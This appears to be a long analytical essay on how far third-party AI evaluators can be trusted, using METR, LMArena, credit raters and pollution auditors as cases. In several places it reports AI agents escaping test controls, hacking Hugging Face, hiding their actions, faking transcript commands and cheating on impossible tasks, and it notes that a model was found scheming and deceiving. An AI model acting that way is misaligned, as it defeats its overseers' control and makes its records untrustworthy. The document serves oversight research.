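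Balesni was also in touch with Greenblatt about a proposal that companies avoid AI designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his draft.

On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR has since hired him.

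#### What each side says

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

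Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it, but later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

OpenAI says it fired the employees for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and not for raising concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which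 makes its objection to her conduct harder to understand.

The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI fired the three researchers. A company looking for a real leak would have reason to worry about disappearing messages sent to its main suspect, although Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley. But all three had recently been outspoken about safety. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish its case. Those reasons wouldn't obviously stop it from giving the researchers a written explanation, which they say they never received.

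#### The effect on people who talk to evaluators

In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak later said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

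This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with OpenAI. But the fear is plausible even if the company had good grounds for the firings. An employee who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak fired may avoid all such conversations. METR declined to comment on the firings. It may have had nothing useful to add, but taking sides would also have been risky for an evaluator that needs OpenAI's permission to return.

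A report can reveal such fear among employees if it states how many the evaluator asked to interview, how many refused, and whether a manager or lawyer was present. Private interviews, which METR has requested, would help, as would relying on documents that staff wrote before the evaluator arrived.

The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The approved list in Apollo's November terms is restrictive, but the people on it at least know they have permission. Evaluators should get written approval for the people, subjects and channels involved, and should never discuss the work with a developer's employees on personal apps, because those employees will suffer most if the company objects later.

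California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but its list of recipients doesn't include private evaluators.

Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, and in November it signed a new agreement with METR, though for a narrower assessment than METR had wanted.

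### Testing without an invitation

An evaluator can avoid much of this pressure by testing products that anyone can buy, because it then doesn't depend on an invitation from the developer. It gives up access to unreleased models and internal records, and the developer can still close the evaluator's account or sue.

Terms of service usually forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, but anyone testing those safeguards has to try. The image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its system could produce near-copies of film scenes. A ban takes effect immediately and costs the company almost nothing, so for most testers it is a more realistic threat than a lawsuit.

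Computer-misuse law is less clear. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises unauthorised access. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. The policy also leaves doubt about whether it covers tests for harms other than security flaws. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law needed to explicitly cover research on bias, toxicity and harmful outputs.

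US copyright law adds a further risk because it bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI trustworthiness. It reasoned that most of the researchers' difficulties came from account bans and terms of service, which an exemption wouldn't change.

#### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which asked developers for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, was not to sue people for good-faith research that followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, was not to suspend their accounts for that research. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, an independent body such as a university could vouch for researchers, or the company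 could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. More than 300 people signed a supporting letter.

The proposal depends on clear disclosure rules, which AI largely lacked. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop that people who test ordinary software know whom to tell about a flaw and when, whereas in AI he had to improvise. A flaw in a model may affect many companies that have built products on that model, so telling only the developer may not be enough. Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, said that AI auditors also lacked protection from retaliation.

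Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its existing promise to security researchers so that it also covers some research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to find software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. It covers only systems the adopting company controls. These promises are useful, but a company that decides for itself who acted in good faith keeps much of its power over its critics.

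Legislators have done less. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Its signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's data. A developer can ordinarily delay publication by no more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. The code covers both of Longpre and colleagues' promises, but it applies only to companies that sign it, and Meta refused to in 2025. No American state law on AI safety has an equivalent, and the FRONTIER Act's immunity was for licensed verifiers, not uninvited testers.

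### How developers can influence a public ranking

Even a public ranking can be exposed to private pressure. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same question, asks which is better, and turns millions of these votes into scores. Developers advertise their high rankings, while LMArena needs their models to keep the ranking interesting and in 2025 began selling them evaluations.

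In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that LMArena had let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the months before it released Llama 4. This practice biases the ranking even if nobody tampers with the votes. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above the versions' true level by luck alone.

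Singh and colleagues tested how much chance affected scores by submitting two identical copies of one model to LMArena. The copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models between them. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the data from LMArena's votes, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than 30%. A developer can use this data to train a model to please LMArena's voters without making it better at much else.

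LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public, that any developer could test privately, and that developers chose how many versions to submit. It said it published scores only for publicly available models because nobody could check a score for an unreleased one. It called the study's simulation flawed for treating versions as equally good, when a developer that picks the best of several different versions may really have a better model. It also disputed some of the figures on open models.

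The point about different versions is fair, and new votes after a release should gradually reduce the effect of a lucky early score. But readers can't separate skill from luck unless they know how many versions the developer tried. The Llama 4 launch also showed that the policy hadn't worked as LMArena described. Meta advertised the score of a version tuned for conversation that people couldn't download, and the downloadable version later ranked far lower. LMArena said Meta had interpreted its policy differently than LMArena expected, and changed the policy.

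Many of the researchers behind the study worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. Their evidence also doesn't show that LMArena favoured large developers in order to win their business. Whatever the motive, the remedy is for LMArena to publish how many private versions each developer tested, limit that number, and stop developers from withdrawing bad scores.

### Who controls what an evaluation runs on

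LMArena designed its own test but relied on developers to supply the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to describe such arrangements. It separates design authority, which is control over what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. It also covers the terms on which the evaluator gets these resources, whether the resources are good enough for the job, and whether the evaluator can choose its targets, publish and keep going without anyone's approval.

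In this scheme, who can take a resource away matters more than who provided it. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but free credits from a technology company as only partly under its control, because the company may end them. By that rule, the donations METR receives would give it more independence than its free tokens do.

They applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025.

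| Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| Africans | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| Africans | Nobody; the project ran no models | 2 | Only over their own critique or analysis |
| Africans | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| Africans | Africans | 2 | High |

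Projects that controlled only the design of their tests never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that this follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat a test. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical conclusions, so the individual cases are more informative. IrokoBench, a test of models in African languages, relied on five separate short-term sources of computing, and its team had documented no way to keep testing new models once those ran out.

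Infrastructure doesn't have to be expensive. SAfriSenti, a South African project on detecting sentiment in text, achieved high independence using its university's hardware and some rented computing, without outside funding, though its reliance on volunteers limited its size. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound in five African countries ran on a single consumer graphics processor. African hospitals supplied the scans and helped collect images but didn't design the evaluation or analyse the results, and more computing wouldn't have given them control.

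Adan and colleagues also examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes and found the same division among richer participants. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya began by annotating and analysing answers in Kiswahili, and in the third exercise it created new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But the reports record no case of either Kenya or Canada running a model itself. Since Canada is a rich country, national income can't be the whole explanation. The published records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

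Control over the scoring tools mattered in the third exercise, where automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but another institute controlled the tools they used. Adan and colleagues don't claim that this division of work caused the errors.

Adan and colleagues ask developers for renewable access lasting several years, including access to a model's internal workings where an evaluation needs it. A contract on those terms could also list the grounds for ending access early and exclude unwelcome findings from that list. The developer could still refuse to renew the contract when it expires.

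## Building a track record, and what reputation can guarantee

A reader who can't see the evidence behind a report can still judge the evaluator by how its earlier reports turned out, as people do with weather forecasters. This requires no legal powers, but it works only if the earlier reports contained claims that later events could contradict.

### What makes a record checkable

A claim needs a date, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards, and it has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. A forecast that a model will pass half of a set of tasks by June meets that second requirement, unlike "AI agents may become dangerous." If an evaluator assesses the same developer repeatedly, readers can see whether the evaluator's opinion changes with the evidence. Published corrections show that it looks for its own mistakes. Findings that it didn't expect, or that hurt its interests, are especially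 persuasive because wishful thinking can't explain them.

METR's trial with programmers contradicted what many of its own staff believed, and METR disclosed a software mistake that had inflated its recent time horizon estimates. It also lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Two of them, six months apart, cover automated research, so readers can compare METR's views as the models improved.

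METR's record of forecasts is thinner. The growth rate of time horizons is a rough forecast that each new model can contradict, though METR has revised the rate. In May 2026, METR also warned in its *Progress Report* that AI agents inside the leading companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This matches the warning only loosely, because OpenAI had launched those agents itself. And because METR said only "plausibly", the warning would not have been proven wrong if no incident had followed. If METR gave odds and a deadline with each such warning, readers could eventually work out how often it was right.

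Apollo Research's record is harder to follow because some of it is in developers' documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reports that Apollo tested an early version of the model, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such an unwelcome finding. But a reader who wants to judge Apollo has to gather such results from many system cards, and each developer decides what its card includes. The two reports that Apollo plans to publish on OpenAI should be easier to find and compare.

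The UK AI Security Institute has a government budget, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but the same government wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In May 2024, the institute reported that users could easily get around the safeguards of five leading models. It identified the models only by colours, so readers couldn't compare the result with a later test of the same developer. Later that year, it named the two models it tested with its American counterpart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Readers can use those results as a baseline for judging both the developers and the institute.

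### METR's security incidents

In March 2026, a METR researcher put an app for running AI agents on a personal cloud server. AI had written the app, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the app, asked one of the agents for the key that gave METR access to a developer's public models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000.

METR (2026) published this account on 31 August. It explained that nobody had noticed the theft because METR's own tests use huge amounts of computing and often produce strange errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that could have alerted it. The theft gives some idea of how much METR's free tokens are worth.

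In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to access unreleased models. METR turned off nearly all its public services. Around the same time, a bug in its public transcript viewer made unpublished test results accessible. The database behind the viewer was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive model outputs. METR took the faulty service offline, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it.

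Outsiders had no obvious way to learn most of this, and disclosing it was embarrassing. The headline of ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* also included the phrase "nobody realized for weeks". METR's account is good evidence of candour because it includes details, such as the restored bug, that an organisation protecting its image would have cut.

The disclosure also has weaknesses. It came more than five months after the March theft began, although METR had alerted the developer whose credits the attacker used. METR showed the text to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes, which it didn't list. In the one-paragraph summary on its website, METR says it believes nobody accessed sensitive information, but omits that some had been exposed. That falls short of METR's own aim of being accurate however short or long the text is.

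Readers will give an evaluator less credit for a mistake that its client announces than for one it discloses itself. In August 2026, Meta said that Irregular, a company it uses for testing, had accidentally given one of Meta's models access to the internet during an evaluation. The model then hacked another company, according to Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta had a reason to emphasise its contractor's part in the breach. Later that month, METR said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outside parties, and promised a fuller account. This statement usefully adds to METR's record because a victim could come forward and prove it wrong.

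METR's rules for protecting secrets reduce the risk of leaks but also limit its public track record. METR gives unreleased models animal codenames, which staff use even when everyone present knows the real name. Staff may say publicly that one developer's model did better than another's on METR's tests, but they should avoid broad claims, such as that no developer is close to a certain ability. METR also warns them against betting in public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge about. These rules are sensible, but they stop some of the best-informed people in the field from building a public record of forecasts.

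METR logs its slips and near-misses with confidential information and reviews what went wrong. It could publish a yearly count without revealing any secrets. The count would inform readers, as well as developers deciding whether to give METR access.

### When shading a report pays

A good record is valuable to an evaluator, and this gives it a reason to stay honest. "Shading" a report means making a finding milder than the evidence supports. An evaluator that cared only about its own gain would shade a report when

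G > p × V

Here G is what the evaluator gains by shading its findings, which may be another contract or continued access. V is the value of the trust it would lose if people found out, and p is the chance that they do. Without that trust, it may lose donations, staff and influence.

Suppose an evaluator that shades a report has a 10% chance of being exposed and would lose $20 million if it were. Its expected loss is $2 million, so reputation would deter it from shading the report for $1 million, but not for $3 million.

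An evaluator that shades a finding is exposed only if someone discovers that the finding was too mild and people conclude that the evaluator softened it deliberately. If the chances of these are 40% and 25%, the chance of exposure is 10%. Confidential evidence lowers both, because outsiders can't reanalyse it and an evaluator under suspicion can say that it justified the verdict. If each falls to 10%, the chance of exposure is 1%.

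| Invented example | Chance of exposure | Value of lost trust | Shading pays if the gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can check the evidence | 10% | $20 million | $2 million |
| Most of the evidence is confidential | 1% | $20 million | $200,000 |
| Others can check it, but exposure would take ten years | 10% | $7.7 million in today's terms | $770,000 |
| The evaluator is about to close | 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |

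The ten-year example discounts future losses by 10% a year. The $200,000 in the confidential case is less than half of the top salary METR has advertised, so even a modest favour from a developer could be worth more than $200,000.

The inequality leaves out the many people who are honest even when lying would benefit them. It also leaves out those who give a friendly developer the benefit of the doubt without realising it. The threat of exposure does little to deter them because they don't think they have anything to hide. Finally, the inequality assumes that an evaluator gains from being known as accurate, but if developers choose the evaluator, it may gain more from being known as lenient.

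### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. The factories chose and paid the auditors. The regulator licensed the auditors and could disqualify those who filed false reports, and no auditor could work for the same factory more than three years in a row. But some auditors evidently skipped some measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

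Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They assigned about half of the factories at random to new rules:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
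- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned more.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that only 7% exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

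Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The same auditing firms reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at their other clients, so the improvement didn't come just from better firms joining the experiment. The factories then cut their pollution. 3ie, which supported the trial, reports that the regulator began changing its audit rules in response.

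Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the changes support one another. A fixed fee would do little good, for instance, if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. The results suggest that licences alone won't make AI auditors honest, since Gujarat's auditors already had them. The Illinois law will also let AI developers choose their auditors, much as the factories did.

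The old system still had some honest auditors. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 auditing firms hired by the factories they audited. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, though the difference was statistically clear for only seven. The more accurate firms seemed to earn more, and their clients faced fewer costly penalties from the regulator. The most likely explanation is that cleaner factories hired strict auditors to show the regulator that they were clean. With only 17 firms, the evidence is suggestive at best.

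A careful AI developer might hire a strict evaluator for the same reason. But the cleaner factories had a regulator to impress. The regulator's head said it knew which auditors were good, and it could cut off a factory's electricity. AI developers have no such regulator, so a strict evaluation brings them a smaller reward.

The bigger difference is that engineers could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant again. A second team can similarly repeat an AI test if it has the same model version and tools, but nobody can measure the true chance that a model will cause a catastrophe and compare it with an evaluator's estimate.

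### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, began without any legal role. In 1909, John Moody published a book of letter grades for American railroad bonds, based largely on public information. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors demanded a higher return to hold it. An outsider with no legal powers could therefore raise a railroad's borrowing costs. Moody earned his money by selling the book, so he didn't need the railroads to approve of their grades.

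The agencies later began to charge the borrowers, Moody's in 1970 and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

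S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, worth roughly $51,000 a year in lower interest to the borrower in 1974. Moody's had rated the same bonds, so a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the rise. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, not with later defaults, so S&P's earlier ratings could have been too harsh. But its ratings rose only for bonds where S&P probably earned higher fees or the borrower had more to gain from a better grade, and greater accuracy wouldn't produce that pattern.

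Charging investors doesn't remove credit raters' conflicts of interest. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that raters may favour positions already held by the investors who pay them, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. An AI evaluator that depends on donations could similarly lean towards its donors' beliefs.

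Competition could in principle help, since readers could abandon a careless agency for a better one. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. Fitch's share of ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare how the older agencies behaved under different amounts of competition.

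As Fitch's market share rose, the older agencies' ratings also rose and became less informative. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high. Becker and Milbourn's main explanation is that an agency protects its reputation because it expects profitable business later, and a new rival reduces those profits, which lowers V in the inequality.

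Bae, Kang and Wang (2016) dispute the result. Their paper *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* accounted differently for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite earlier work in which the agencies' concern for their reputation outweighed their conflicts of interest. The safest conclusion is that adding evaluators won't automatically make each one more careful. This matters for AI because a developer can more easily replace a strict evaluator when similar ones are available.

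Bond ratings are also easier to check than AI evaluations. S&P and Moody's rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the borrower refuses to pay for the rating, whereas an AI developer can turn an evaluator away. The agencies have rated thousands of borrowers, and enough have defaulted for economists to compare the ratings with the outcomes. Even so, Becker and Milbourn call this feedback slow and imprecise, because defaults are rare and may come many years after the rating.

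### Product testers without legal power

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests products for safety, and manufacturers print its mark on those that pass. *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, describes how UL began in 1894 with money from fire insurers. Electric wiring was new, and the insurers had to pay when it burned a building down. UL's first official test was of an asbestos paper that its maker claimed was fireproof and didn't absorb moisture. UL confirmed that the paper was fireproof but rejected the claim about moisture. The next year, it completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

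UL could not ban a product, but insurers used its results to judge risks, so its approval was worth having. In 1906, it introduced labels, and its inspectors visited factories to check that the goods on sale matched the sample it had tested. In 1917, it began to rely on fees from manufacturers instead of support from insurers, which created the same conflict of interest that the rating agencies later faced. UL's main protection was that manufacturers paid whether their products passed or failed, and around that time only about half passed.

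A manufacturer could have chosen a more lenient tester, but insurers would have valued that tester's label less. Insurers lost money when a tester was wrong, which made UL's reputation valuable. No group in AI has both a similar financial stake and regular evidence. Fire insurers saw many fires every year, while an insurer covering AI catastrophes would have almost no past claims to study. A UL inspector could also compare a lamp on the production line with the one tested in the laboratory, whereas a developer may change a model within weeks of its evaluation.

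Asbestos also shows how a careful tester can answer its question correctly and miss a worse danger. UL's history acknowledges that work by UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos did resist fire, and the history argues that it saved many lives, but it also killed people who inhaled it. An AI evaluator could accurately test whether a model helps with biological weapons and miss a harm that nobody had thought to look for.

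The magazine Consumer Reports is more independent than UL or any of the leading AI evaluators. It accepts no advertising or free samples, a policy that would rule out the free tokens METR receives. In January 2007, it reported that 10 of 12 infant car seats gave poor protection in simulated crashes. It had meant to test side impacts at 38 miles per hour, but Associated Press (2007) reported that the tests were closer to 70.

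Consumer Reports withdrew the article two weeks after publication, one day after evidence of the error surfaced. It wrote to nearly six million subscribers to apologise, then gave two outside experts its documents and let them interview staff. According to The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies* (2007), the experts traced the misjudgments mainly to the magazine's decision to develop the side-impact tests without much outside advice. It made that decision partly because its policy was to limit contact with industry and government to protect its independence.

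The magazine promised to consult more outside experts, to disclose when another laboratory had run a test, and to look harder at surprising results. An AI evaluator could copy these measures and the outside investigation. The case also supports showing developers a draft, since they may spot a mistake that an isolated evaluator would miss. But other engineers can establish that a crash speed was wrong, whereas if an evaluator misreads a developer's confidential documents, only the developer's own staff may be able to prove it, and they have no reason to correct a mistake that favours them.

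### Errors that may never come to light

Reputation gives the least protection against mistakes about rare catastrophes. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a developer's AI will cause a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 per year, when the truth is 1 in 100. Even at the true rate, there is a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. After those ten years, a reader who first thought the two figures equally likely should be only about 52% confident in the evaluator's figure.

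An evaluator that exaggerates the danger is just as hard to catch, because it can say that its warnings made people more careful. If a large catastrophe did happen, losing its reputation would be a trivial penalty for an evaluator that had missed it.

Evaluators can build a track record on events that are smaller and more frequent than catastrophes. They can forecast how a new model will score, whether a safeguard will withstand a month of attacks, or whether a developer will report a serious incident by a given date. Some findings can also be checked directly. When METR finds a hole in a company's monitoring, the company's engineers can confirm it. A good record is evidence of skill and honesty, so it gives readers some reason to trust the same evaluators' judgement about catastrophe. But skill at finding software flaws may not carry over to estimating the chance of something that has never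 happened.

Other people can also raise the chance of exposure by checking evaluators' work. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good AI audits are. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but it would need government backing. A donor could start on a smaller scale now by paying one evaluator to repeat a random fifth of another's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and to publish every difference.

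## Judging an evaluator's report: two worked examples

Few readers will ever compile an evaluator's track record. Most have a single report, often in a reporter's or the developer's summary, and want to know how much of it to believe. Seven questions can help:

1. Who chose the evaluator, and who paid? Free computing counts as well as fees.
2. What could the evaluator see, and what was out of reach?
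3. Who set the questions? An evaluator can answer a narrow question perfectly and never touch the one that matters.
4. How long did it have, compared with the amount of material?
5. Who could change the text, and how did they use that power?
6. Does the evidence support the stated conclusion? Some of a report's conclusions are usually much better supported than others.
7. What would the public have seen if the result had been bad for the developer?

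The first five questions are about terms and are best answered before reading the findings, because a striking finding makes weak terms easy to overlook. If a report leaves one unanswered, a reader can ask the evaluator, and a refusal to answer is a reason for doubt.

METR led the work in both examples below, so most of the contrast between them comes from the terms and the subject.

### The Hugging Face investigation

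In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as a research prototype that the company had not intended to release.

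METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. The report describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail for a reader to answer most of the seven questions.

#### Money and access

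OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July and could have chosen someone else, or nobody. METR took no fee, but it used free computing on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. This was hardly a gift, since the team used it to read OpenAI's logs, but it did let OpenAI decide how fast the team could work. OpenAI first capped use at 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the cap at METR's request to 180 million and later to 400 million.

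The team received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. It also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But it couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data.

It also couldn't run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the team could only read what the agents had done, and couldn't rerun them under different conditions to find out why. METR considers such experiments important. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside experts be able to run the models involved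 and analyse their training data.

#### The seven questions in the agreement

The agreement limited the team to seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had published the day before, on matters such as the order of events, the agents' reasoning and whether the agents hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

That was a fair question. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be hacked in the required way, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. But this answer shifts some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test. The agreement excluded several questions whose answers might have shifted it back: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its own investigation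 and planned fixes were any good.

The investigation also covered a short period. Its formal window was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the evidence covers about a week. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the break-in at OpenAI continued after 13 July. Readers therefore can't learn from the report how long the unauthorised activity lasted.

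#### Six days and a billion words

OpenAI first allowed two days on its premises, then invited the team back twice, for six days in total. The team began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and noted in its second draft that the data were incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had interacted with the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. A report written after the first two days would have described only a sample that OpenAI had judged relevant.

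Even in six days, people could read very little of the material. METR says many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 22 years to read them all. The team gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

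Sol was a poor choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on it. METR found that its AI analysts had missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summary didn't make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive, and a second analyst, asked to look again, suggested that the first had overstated the problem. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied to protect the other agents, but wasn't confident it would have noticed. After publication, Greenblatt wrote in a post quoted by Mother Jones that the AI analysts' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

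METR is right that nobody could have done this investigation in the time available without AI. Having another developer's model reread a sample of the logs would still have helped. OpenAI might have refused to send its logs to a competitor, but the team could have avoided that problem by running a downloadable model on OpenAI's machines.

#### Control of the text

METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. METR quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times in its private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 of those excerpts in the public version. METR paraphrased others and labeled them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to a notice on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes a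 cut.

METR wrote in a footnote that it was "consciously aware" that its work might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stood by its substantive claims. Because a concern unrelated to the strength of the evidence influenced these choices, readers have reason to trust the report's facts more than its tone.

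#### How well the evidence supports the findings

The best-supported finding is the scale of the incident, which Painter later described to the Senate. To find out how many agents its data had missed, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. If agents outside its data had written a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 should have come from them. METR concluded that the agents in its data produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, it had a record of a little over 90% of that activity.

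Its figures for attempts to tamper with records are less firm. An AI classifier found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in altering their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering. The classifier also found 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which agents had successfully faked some of the recorded commands. METR knew of cases that the classifier had missed, so the true share is probably higher.

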